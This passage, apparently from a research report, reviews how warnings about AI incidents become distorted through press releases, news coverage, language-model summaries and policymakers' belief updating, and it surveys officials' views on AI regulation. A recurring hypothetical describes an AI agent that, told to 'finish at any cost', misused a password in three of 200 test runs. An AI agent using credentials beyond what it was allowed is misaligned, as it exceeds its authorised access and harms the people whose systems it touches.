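The first row describes people who reason correctly, so if officials failed the test, it would show that they double-count but would not cast doubt on the rule. Researchers can run the test as an experiment, and they have measured how officials update their beliefs in related experiments.

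Dye's prediction is much harder to test. OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 breach after Hugging Face did, as the model predicts once a victim has spoken. But a company that had always planned to publish, and needed a few more days to finish its investigation, would have done the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare incidents that outsiders already knew about with those they did not, which is impossible for incidents that companies kept secret.

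## Experiments on how warnings change as they are passed on

Psychologists use transmission chains to study distortion that has no strategic motive. In these experiments, each participant retells to the next what the previous one said, as in the game of telephone. Other researchers compare scientific papers with the press releases and news stories about them, and several teams have recently run similar tests on language models.

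### Chains of people

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports the first such experiment on information about a risk. The researchers chose triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was disputed and which almost none of their participants had heard of. In each of 15 chains, the first person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles that took different views of it. That person then discussed triclosan with a second participant for as long as they liked, without access to the articles. The second participant then talked to a third, and so on for up to ten people.

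Most of the facts disappeared early. In the chain that the paper describes in detail, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of them came up again in the next conversation and three reached the end, all distorted. Participants also added seven new pieces, two of which survived. Across all the chains, a given piece was most likely to vanish in the first two retellings, after which the risk settled at about 20% per retelling. No category of information was significantly more likely to be lost than the others, but the categories were subjects such as side effects and personal anecdotes, so the experiment can't show whether people drop caveats sooner than facts.

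The chains also became less alike. In the first conversations, 53% of what one chain discussed was missing from another, and by the tenth position 87% was. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding. Two legislators who hear about the same AI incident through different people could likewise receive accounts with little in common, and might think they were about two different incidents.

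Reassuring statements faded faster than alarming ones. On the fitted curves, about 11% of the reassuring statements and 24% of the alarming ones were left by the tenth position. In the invented password case, the reassuring details (the 197 uneventful runs and the absence of customer data on the server) would probably be lost first.

Retellers' own views also seem to have affected what they passed on. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts of what they had heard and keep or add to the alarming ones, while less worried people did the opposite. The correlation was weak, at 0.25, and it used ratings that participants gave after their conversations, so an alarming conversation could have both raised someone's rating and given them alarming things to repeat. The evidence that tone influenced listeners is stronger. On average, their ratings moved almost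 halfway from their initial view towards the tone of the message.

I would be wrong to read these results as a law that warnings always grow, and Moussaïd and colleagues don't claim one.

Their participants were already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics (an average of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1). In their computer simulations, groups of like-minded people shifted the message towards what they already believed, even if it had started out neutral or on the other side. If this holds outside the simulations, an AI incident should sound more serious after people who fear AI pass the account on, and less serious after people who think the fears are overblown do.

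Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether the kind of risk affects how information changes as it is passed on. Seven of their chains passed on information about nuclear energy, which people tend to dread as uncontrollable and catastrophic, and seven about food additives, which people dread less. The first person in each chain read four documents that together contained 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. Even though the messages were written, participants distorted more than 40% of the statements at a typical step.

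Negative statements made up 74% of the statements in the nuclear messages and 65% of those in the food additive messages. The share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains. The authors conclude that messages about dreaded risks become negative faster, but the difference between the two trends was not statistically significant, so the data support this less well than they appear to. A safer conclusion is that the nuclear messages were more negative overall.

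At the sixth position, each chain split in two. One person saw only the fifth person's message, while the other also received the four original documents. Access to the originals cut the distortion rate from 61% to 20% and led people to add many more statements. But their messages about nuclear energy were still more negative than those of the first writers, and not significantly less negative than those of people who never saw the originals. Jagiello and Hills call the reintroduction of balanced information ineffectual at reducing bias, though with only seven nuclear messages in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate improvement. An aide who attaches the company's full report to a memo can probably expect it to correct factual errors, but it may not correct the tone.

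The tone of the message people received predicted the tone of the message they wrote much better than their prior view did. People wrote messages about 6 percentage points more negative when the message they received was 10 points more negative, but only about 2 points more negative when their initial rating of the risk was 10 points higher. People who said they knew more about the topic changed their own opinions less and wrote less negative messages, though the link with message tone was not significant for nuclear energy. None of them were specialists, and even the most knowledgeable third rated their knowledge at only 39 to 71 out of 100.

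The participants in both experiments were lay people with nothing at stake. Those in Jagiello and Hills's experiment were in their early twenties on average and took part for a chance to win a £20 voucher. A legislative aide can keep the documents, phone the author and lose a job over a bad mistake, which should all reduce distortion. But an aide may have only ten minutes for a subject that the volunteers could discuss without a time limit. Calm volunteers may also behave differently from people in a crisis. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* describes an experiment with the same triclosan articles in which stress weakened the drift towards alarm.

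### Press releases and health news

Participants in a laboratory chain all have the same role, whereas real findings pass through institutions and newsrooms. People who dislike the resulting headlines usually blame the reporter. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined whether reporters deserve that blame. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the underlying papers and 668 news stories.

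They counted a release or a story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper in giving readers direct advice, making causal claims from a correlation, or applying results from animals, cells or simulations to humans.

| Type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
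| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These rates imply that roughly 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories, depending on the type of exaggeration, followed a release that was already exaggerated. Reporters added exaggeration in 10% to 18% of the stories whose release had none. When a release gave exaggerated advice, 42% of the stories left the exaggeration out.

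Scientists usually help draft press releases and approve them before they go out, so they share the blame with press officers. The universities seem to have gained little from exaggerating. News outlets covered 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sumner and colleagues measured exaggeration against the original paper, without assuming that the paper was right. If the paper overstated its results, a press release that repeated the overstatement counted as accurate, so the true rates of exaggeration are probably higher. The study was also observational, and some papers may be easy to overstate, so a press officer and a reporter could have exaggerated the same result independently.

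Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, to find out whether the wording of press releases affects news stories. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases shortly before issue, and the researchers assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence, for instance by writing that wine "may increase" cancer risk if the study was only observational. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the control group got a trivial change such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any change. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each release belonged to.

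The randomised comparison showed small effects. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had set out to change the claims in the release, and in 52% when they had not. This difference was statistically significant, even though headlines are usually written by sub-editors, who are a step further from the release than reporters. It came mostly from the group that received both suggestions. Two other differences could be due to chance. The main claims in the text matched the evidence in 62% and 60% of stories, and 15% of stories included a statement about cause and effect with the suggestion, compared with 10% without it.

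Comparing the releases as the press offices issued them gives much larger differences. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the release's headline did, and in 32% when it did not. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 20% of stories when the release contained one, and in under 1% when it did not. But this comparison is not randomized, and careful press offices may differ from careless ones in other ways.

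The randomised effects were small partly because the groups' releases ended up so similar. Many press offices had started to write more cautiously before the researchers suggested anything, and they rejected about 40% of the suggested statements about cause. As a result, 40% of the releases in the groups with that suggestion contained such a statement, compared with 17% of the rest. This 23-point gap in the releases produced a 5-point gap in the news, or about one extra news story with such a statement for every five releases that gained one. That is close to the 20% from the non-randomised comparison, which is some reason to think that the releases cause the difference, but the 5-point gap might be due to chance.

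More cautious press releases did not receive detectably less coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases received coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to align the claims. Coverage was 53% for releases with added statements and 56% for those without. Press offices' habits may also be fairly easy to change. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that universities' causal claims became more careful after the 2014 study.

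Reporters almost never added a caveat that was missing from the press release, and four out of five stories left it out even when the release included it. In the password case, most stories would probably have left out the instruction to "finish at any cost" even if the company had mentioned it, but the company's omission made it nearly certain that they would.

A university wants its health research to sound important, whereas an AI company usually wants its incident to sound minor. The health studies therefore support the idea that news follows the institution's release, but they aren't evidence that an AI company's release will exaggerate. A company announcing research on dangerous behaviour in a test may be closer to the university's position, especially if it also wants to show how capable its model is. Health reporters can also check a release against a published paper, but for most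 AI incidents the equivalent would be the investigators' internal report, which reporters cannot get.

### Claims about AI research

Some overstatement may enter before a press officer is involved. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counts words that stress qualities such as novelty, importance and scale in abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The frequency of these words rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, much faster than in papers outside machine learning. *SciZoom* (2026) finds that hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" became 22.8% less frequent in machine learning abstracts after language models came into wide use.

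Both analyses count words without checking them against results. Machine learning advanced greatly in those years, so some of the stronger language may have been justified. The timing fits the theory that researchers' AI writing assistants remove hedges, but researchers competing for attention in a crowded field might have removed them on their own.

Newspaper coverage of AI seems more cautious than its reputation suggests. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed three prominent American dailies and found mostly cautious coverage that dealt more with everyday uses than with speculative futures. The tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester press release, describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between 2020 and 2023 that also found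 more critical reporting than people had assumed. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, was more pessimistic. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he wrote that industry sources tend to lead the reporting and that journalists often take their claims at face value.

These views are compatible if reporters are sceptical in general but rely on the company for details. Tone is also a poor guide to accuracy, since both gloomy and cheerful articles can repeat a company's wrong figure. A better test would use Sumner and colleagues' method to compare AI stories line by line with the technical reports behind them.

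### Summaries by language models

An aide with an hour to read a 60-page technical report may well ask a chatbot for a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the quantity or group it applies to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. In the password case, a summary would make all three changes if it turned "the agent used the password in three of 200 runs" into "AI agents misuse passwords and companies should restrict them".

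Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. The table gives results for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already contained a broad conclusion.

| Model | Broad conclusions after a simple request | Broad conclusions after a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
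| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy led every model in the table except Claude to draw broad conclusions more often. Peters and Chin-Yee do not know why. They also report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew broad conclusions in 40% of its summaries, twice the rate of the abstracts. That was only one summary fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, whose difference from the originals was significant.

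Human experts did better than the models. For 100 full medical articles, the researchers also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which specialists write for other doctors. These were not significantly broader than the articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. Humans might have done less well if the summaries had come from a university press office.

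The standard is strict enough that changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as an overgeneralisation, though few readers would be misled. The models also date from March 2025 or earlier, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. Summaries are still worth checking for overgeneralisation, because someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that it left out "three of 200".

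*Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and two leading language models differ in how they interpret sentences without a quantity, such as "agents misuse passwords". Scientists who write this way may unknowingly lead their readers to generalise too far. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. An aide who gives a chatbot only the executive summary could therefore get a more confident account than the full report supports.

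Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, built transmission chains made up entirely of AI agents. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word invented news article about library renovations and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each. On average, about nine of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared quickly, with half of the hedges gone after a single step.

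An AI incident is retold far fewer than a hundred times before it reaches a legislator, but the hedges vanished quickly enough to make the result relevant to short chains. However, the article contained only two hedges, and the claims it attributed to people vanished just as fast. Some hedges probably disappeared along with the statements they qualified, which shortens an account without making it falsely certain.

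In a second experiment, on certainty, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but wording that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten had converged on moderate confidence, about 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The model had made the tentative versions more certain and the overconfident ones less so. This might sometimes help, for example by toning down an advocate's letter. But a legislator who received two such summaries could no longer tell which rested on solid evidence and which on a guess.

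A balanced text about data privacy also fared badly. On average, fewer than one of its three perspectives survived, and the share of texts that acknowledged any trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. Using several models may not help. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate texts back and forth between languages and found that adding languages or models to a chain often increased distortion.

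Ghafouri and Ferrara also showed people either the original texts or the versions that had been retold 100 times. Readers rated the retold versions as more credible and more polished, but remembered fewer facts from them. These readers had no decision to make and no reason to question what they read. A senator's staff have reason to question a retold warning and can ask for the original, but none of these experiments tested whether legislators, officials or aides would do so.

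## Experiments with legislators and officials

Nearly all experiments on legislators and officials have been about schools, taxes or aid programmes. The main exception is an email experiment about AI on American state legislators, which measured whether they looked at the material, not what they believed afterwards.

### Stories and expert information about AI

*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports an experiment from late 2021. Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails at random. Two told a story, two offered expert information with fact sheets, and two only described the think tank, as a control. Within each pair, one email stressed economic and geopolitical competition and the other stressed ethical and social effects.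 The stories included the growing rivalry between the US and China and the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, so they concluded that stories worked just as well. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, regardless of party. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

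These increases are relative, so if three in every hundred control offices had clicked, a 34% increase would mean only one more office in every hundred. Clicks also don't measure belief, since an aide might click just to find out what the group is lobbying for. Schiff and Schiff's article for a London School of Economics blog blurs this distinction by calling stories "at least as persuasive as expert information". It also gives the increase for stories as 30% instead of 34%. Someone who read only the article could easily write in a memo that stories change legislators' minds about AI, which the experiment did not test.

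*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) reports that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. The email experiment supports opening an incident briefing with what happened, but it gives no reason to expect that readers will agree with the conclusion or notice the caveats.

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, came closer to measuring belief. He worked inside a Southern state legislature, gave legislators information about randomly chosen bills and observed whether their positions on those bills changed. His dissertation also covers the cues legislators take from each other. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* presents his work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. It also describes related research on legislators who move to a new committee mid-term.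 Colleagues who usually cosponsor bills with them start to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. A committee member who attends a briefing on an AI incident may therefore pass on what they learned, including any mistakes, to colleagues who did not attend.

### How far a finding moves an official's estimate

To measure belief updating (how far a person's estimate moves when new evidence arrives), researchers usually ask for an estimate, present a finding and ask again. The weight that someone gives the finding is the share of the distance they move towards it:

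weight = (new estimate − old estimate) ÷ (finding − old estimate)

Someone who ignores the finding gives it a weight of 0, and someone who adopts it outright gives it a weight of 1. If both the person's uncertainty and the finding's follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule sets the correct weight:

correct weight = (person's uncertainty)² ÷ [(person's uncertainty)² + (finding's uncertainty)²]

Suppose an official thinks that an agent misuses passwords in about 2% of runs, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points. An evaluator then reports a rate of 6%. If the evaluator tested about 560 runs, the finding's uncertainty is about 1 point, so the official should give it a weight of 0.8 and raise the estimate to 5.2%. If the evaluator tested only 35 runs, the uncertainty is about 4 points, so the finding should get a weight of 0.2 and the estimate should rise only to 2.8%. An official who doesn't notice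 the difference in sample size might say 4% in both cases.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran an experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors. The officials estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid for the result of a real study, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, they offered 45 of their 100 tickets, worth roughly $36, and 99% offered something. The researchers gave most of them the result for free, regardless of their bids, so that the experiment would not cover only the officials most eager to see it.

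On average, the officials gave the finding about a third of the weight and their earlier estimate the rest. But 28% did not move at all, 15% moved away from the finding and 13% overshot it, though some of this variation is probably noise because they could answer only in coarse steps. They moved about as readily towards disappointing results as towards encouraging ones. If legislators are similar, one good report on an incident will typically move them part of the way, and more than a quarter will not move.

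Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found more bias. They recruited 400 people through workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, mostly programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Few of them would make a final decision, but Vivalt and Coville point out that senior people often rely on briefings from staff like these.

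The respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of two hypothetical programmes on school enrolment. They then saw results from two more studies, including one that was 2 percentage points above or below their own average estimate. In the analysis that excluded extreme answers, they gave the new results 0.17 more weight when those results were better than expected. With a stricter cut-off for extreme answers, the gap shrank to 0.08 and could be due to chance. The policymakers expected larger effects than the researchers did and were surer of them, even though they were less familiar with the programmes. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how biased their updating was.

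What counts as good news about an AI incident depends on the listener. A minister who has promised investment in AI might readily accept a statement that no customer data leaked, and respond less to a later correction. The sponsor of a licensing bill might doubt the statement and readily accept the correction. This extrapolates from how people judged aid programmes, which most of them presumably wanted to work. Hjort and colleagues did not find the same bias, which is a further reason for caution. Someone briefing both politicians could still ask each for an estimate beforehand, which would make a lopsided response easier to spot.

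### Noticing how certain and how large a finding is

Vivalt and Coville also varied the width of the confidence interval, the range that shows how precise an estimate is. People appeared to give it too little attention. In a simulation with six studies, a person with the typical biases became too sure of the result, with a 95% range 2.2 percentage points wide when the evidence justified 3.2. The direct evidence for this neglect is weaker, because the main test was significant in only one of three versions. Respondents did take some account of uncertainty. When 308 of them divided a small fund of real money, the share they gave to cash transfers was 8.4 percentage points lower if the results had wide intervals.

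The way researchers express uncertainty may affect how much people value precise results. In a follow-up, 877 online workers bid for study results of varying precision. With correct updating, they would have offered 39.8 tokens for the most precise results and 4.9 for the least precise. They offered 22.4 and 17.4 when they saw confidence intervals, but 25.9 and 14.6 when they saw the equivalent sample sizes. They also offered more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval from the same data, though the two contain the same information. None of the workers were officials, so this is only tentative evidence for describing the password case as "three of 200 runs" rather than "1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 4.3%", or at least for including both.

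Officials respond to sample size. The Brazilian officials in Hjort and colleagues' study offered 9% more for large studies than for small ones and gave them more weight (0.46 against 0.33), though probably still less weight than they should have. Nakajima (2021) found that American state and local education officials also preferred larger studies, and studies from places like their own. But they had no preference between experiments and observational studies, which are usually worse at showing what caused a result. An official might similarly be impressed that a test covered 2,000 runs without asking whether staff had told the AI agent to finish at any cost.

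People can also underreact to the size of an effect. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees the most they would pay from their department's budget for each of six hypothetical programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted and whether they changed the outcome that ultimately mattered or only an intermediate one. When a programme's impact was 1% greater, the employees valued it only 0.33% more.

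A summary from the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* reports that, in a sample of 192 employees from 22 agencies, doubling a program's impact raised its valuation by 33%. If the elasticity of 0.33 applies at every size of impact, doubling the impact should raise the valuation by only about 26% (2^0.33 ≈ 1.26). The error is harmless here, but it came from a government evaluation office whose staff know the study well.

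Toma and Bell tested two ways of making a programme's size easier to notice. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the response from 0.33% to about 0.59%. A calculator that converted the total cost into an annual cost per person affected raised it to about 0.53%. The calculator added no facts that the employees did not already have, so part of the weak response probably came from the difficulty of the task. There is no correct valuation, though, and an official may have good reasons to value a small programme almost as much as a large one. In an incident briefing, staff could put the new incident next to a familiar one and give both as rates, such as three in 200 runs for one agent and eleven in 200 for another.

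### Evidence that contradicts a politician's position

The federal employees had no obvious political reason to misread the figures. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when politicians do have such a reason. They surveyed 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of the national total, about whether public or private organisations should provide public services, which Danish parties have argued over for decades.

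Later in the survey, some councillors saw satisfaction figures for two fictitious schools and had to say which performed better. One had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the other had 47 and 9. The second school had fewer satisfied parents but a higher satisfaction rate, 84% against 77%. Other councillors saw similar figures about road maintenance. When the schools or road companies had neutral names such as "School A", between 73% and 77% of councillors answered correctly, and their views on privatisation made no significant difference.

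When the labels were "public" and "private", councillors' views on privatisation strongly affected their answers. They were right 84% to 98% of the time when the figures suited their position, but only 38% to 61% when the figures conflicted with it most. The effect was significant in three of the four comparisons. A sample of ordinary Danes showed a broadly similar bias. The experiment tested whether people could read a table correctly and did not measure whether they then changed their minds about privatisation.

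The labels on an incident report might have the same effect if a committee has already split over an AI bill. A legislator could misread a company's figures because they come from the company. Briefing writers should probably calculate the percentages, because "84% against 77%" leaves less room for a convenient mistake than four raw counts. Leaving out the source would be a bad solution, since legislators need it to judge the report.

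#### More evidence and a duty to justify

In another experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues gave councillors one, three or five rows of figures about rehabilitation after injuries, all favouring the same provider. They expected more evidence to reduce the influence of political attitudes, but the influence seemed to grow. In a headline in their popular article *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, team members Dahlmann and Petersen put it more strongly, writing that politicians given more evidence "double down".

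The data provide weak support for this. Only one of four comparisons, between five rows and one row when the private provider was better, was statistically significant. For that comparison, the fitted model implies that the strongest supporters of private provision improved from about 77% correct with one row to 92% with five, while the strongest supporters of public provision fell from about 50% to 42%. Most of the widening gap therefore came from people getting better at reading figures they liked. Dahlmann and Petersen believe that evidence eventually affects political attitudes, because few politicians can stay credible while denying unambiguous evidence for years. For an incident briefing, this suggests that adding more evidence is unlikely to win over an opponent quickly, but not that it will do much harm.

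Christensen and Moynihan (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested a remedy that had reduced several kinds of bias in ordinary people. They told some participants in advance that they would have to justify their answer to someone who disagreed. Participants again compared a public and a private provider, this time of elderly care.

| Participants | Correct when the figures most contradicted their attitude | Correct when the figures most supported it |
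|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no justification | 57% | 92% |
| Politicians asked to justify | 44% | 98% |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% |
| Public asked to justify | 47% | 81% |

Having to justify their answers seems to have made ordinary people less biased, although the evidence for this was marginal. It made politicians significantly more biased. In a separate test, politicians who had to justify their answers spent 21% longer looking at the information, so laziness is not a good explanation for the bias. Christensen and Moynihan suspect that politicians learn on the job to defend positions. The effect appeared among councillors who had been in office for five years or more, but not among those elected the year before. When the figures were inconvenient, the experienced councillors more often argued from local circumstances instead. The researchers did not design the experiment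 to test this explanation, so it needs replication.

Both Danish teams surveyed the country's councillors in late 2014, and their samples probably overlap almost completely, so the finding that councillors misread inconvenient figures should not count as two independent results. If the result about justification holds up, a senator should see the evidence from an incident privately before having to defend a view of the incident at a televised hearing.

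### Why Brazilian mayors acted on research

Hjort and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment with the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities, and its results look far more encouraging than the Danish ones. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and 37.9% of those invited came. The presenter explained the evidence that such letters work and handed out a short written summary.

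Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether they were sending the letters. About 32% of control municipalities were, and attending the session raised that figure by 10 percentage points. Since most invited mayors did not attend, this implies that being invited raised it by only about 4 points on average. Beliefs about the letters had also changed, even among the tax staff who worked for the mayors.

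The session may have worked partly because it reminded mayors that the letters existed, or because an organisation they trusted seemed to recommend them. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The result is still encouraging for someone briefing officials on an incident, because a single session with a specific, usable conclusion affected what governments did more than a year later.

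Of the several differences that could explain why the Brazilian results are better, political stakes are probably the most important. A Danish councillor who admits that the private school did better concedes a point to the other side, whereas few mayors have a political position against reminder letters to defend. The Danish experiment supports this explanation, since political views made no significant difference among councillors who saw neutral names instead of the labels. AI may be moving from low political stakes, as in the Brazilian case, towards higher ones, as in the Danish case. Early American AI policy appeared bipartisan, but *How new issues become polarized*, which draws partly on a survey of 129 state legislators, examines whether that will last.

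Officials' willingness to act probably also depends on what a policy costs and whom it hurts. Reminder letters are cheap and bring in revenue. A rule that developers must keep logs of their test systems would be closer to the letters than a licensing regime, which would leave some groups clearly worse off. But cost can't explain everything, because the Brazilian officials also changed their estimates for early childhood programmes, which are much more expensive. They only had to state a belief about those programmes, so the experiment does not show whether they would have funded one.

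The Brazilian findings were also easier to understand, because officials got the result directly from a presenter or a tablet, while the Danish councillors had to work it out from raw counts. A hard calculation gives people more chances to stop at the answer they prefer. The measures differed too. An official who moved a third of the way towards a finding counted as a success in the Brazilian experiment, whereas a councillor's answer in the Danish one was either right or wrong. No one has varied the stakes, the cost and the clarity in a single experiment, so their relative importance is unknown.

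The mayors at the session had also chosen to attend. Legislators who attend an optional briefing on an AI incident will probably also be more receptive than their colleagues, so an evaluator who judges the briefing by their reaction will overestimate its effect on the whole legislature.

### Evidence about AI risk

A limited search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that presented evidence of AI risk to legislators, officials or their staff, though some may exist. The closest study it found is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University. Among people with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. The self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them, but the survey included few experts.

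The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for the result among newcomers. Nine people all moving up would give exactly this ratio if each had a 50% chance of moving up by chance alone, so the group may have been very small. The ratio is evidence that the event changed people's views, not that the new views were more accurate. The audience had also chosen to attend, and many already leaned towards agreement. Confidence rose even among people whose estimates stayed the same. A briefing might likewise make legislators more confident in what they already thought about an incident, and asking them for both an estimate and a level of confidence would help check this.

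A more direct experiment seems feasible, since Schiff and Schiff emailed thousands of offices and Hjort and colleagues persuaded hundreds of busy officials to spend half an hour on a tablet. Researchers could give legislative aides an evaluator's report on an invented incident, followed by three news stories that copy it, and ask after each one how likely the same thing is to happen in customers' systems. If the aides' estimates rose with each story even though they knew its source, they would be double-counting the report. Half of the aides could also receive a version of the report that mentions that the AI was instructed to finish at any cost, which would show whether a caveat changes estimates when it reaches aides.

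## Surveys of what policymakers believe about AI and whom they rely on

Under Bayes' rule, what an official believes after reading an incident report depends partly on what the official believed before. Surveys are the main evidence about those earlier beliefs. Most ask general questions about AI, such as whether the government should regulate it, and many of the answers are older than they appear.

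### Support for regulation

The most carefully sampled survey, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), used random samples of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It received 524 responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, so the results show officials' views before and after its release.

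The share who agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The two rounds used independent samples, so the survey doesn't measure how many individuals changed their minds. But the second sample was slightly more Republican than the first, so the change in party mix doesn't explain the growing support for regulation. ChatGPT probably explains much of it, though Hatz and colleagues do not rule out other influences.

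These results are dated, since few local officials in 2023 would have come across an AI agent that could break into another company's systems. Most respondents thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half did not feel well enough informed to make any.

*How new issues become polarized*, published in January 2026, surveyed 129 state legislators between December 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators as a follow-up to Schiff and Schiff's email experiment, and under 2% took part. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. A bigger worry is that offices willing to fill in a survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than the rest.

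Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say that it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait. They differed over how to do it, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation.

For Congress, the evidence comes mainly from polls of aides. *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that 57% of aides in a CNCT Capitol Pulse poll supported a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that support was almost the same in both parties. The pollster's use of the word "reasonable" probably raised support, since few people would object to a combination described that way. The Institute for Family Studies describes the result as support for a "decentralized approach", which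 leaves out the federal half of the answer, and it doesn't say how many aides took part.

HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports another Capitol Pulse result, which puts aides' support for federal regulation at 86%. This figure is the average of 77% for Republican aides and 96% for Democratic aides, so it equals the share of all respondents only if the two groups were about the same size. "Nearly unanimous" is also generous, since 23% of the Republican aides chose private industry instead.

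Penta Group, a consultancy that advises companies on dealing with Washington, asked federal policymakers and staff which areas most needed more federal regulation. AI came first, with 51% placing it in their top three (Penta Group, *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress*, 2026).

| What people supported or chose | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Careful management" of AI | State legislators, 2021–22 | 96% |
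| Regulation by government rather than private industry | Congressional aides | 86% |
| "AI should be regulated by the government" | Local officials, 2023 | 74% |
| Starting to regulate now rather than waiting | State legislators, 2021–22 | 65% |
| A "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules | Congressional aides, published early 2026 | 57% |
| AI among the top three areas in need of more federal regulation | Federal policymakers and staff, 2026 | 51% |
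| A law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products | State legislators, 2021–22 | 45% |

Support among the same state legislators ranged from 45% to 96% depending on the question, so a memo that says "most lawmakers support AI regulation" should quote the question. Supporting regulation is also different from expecting it to pass. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey, only 11% of respondents thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework.

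### National security officials and loss of control

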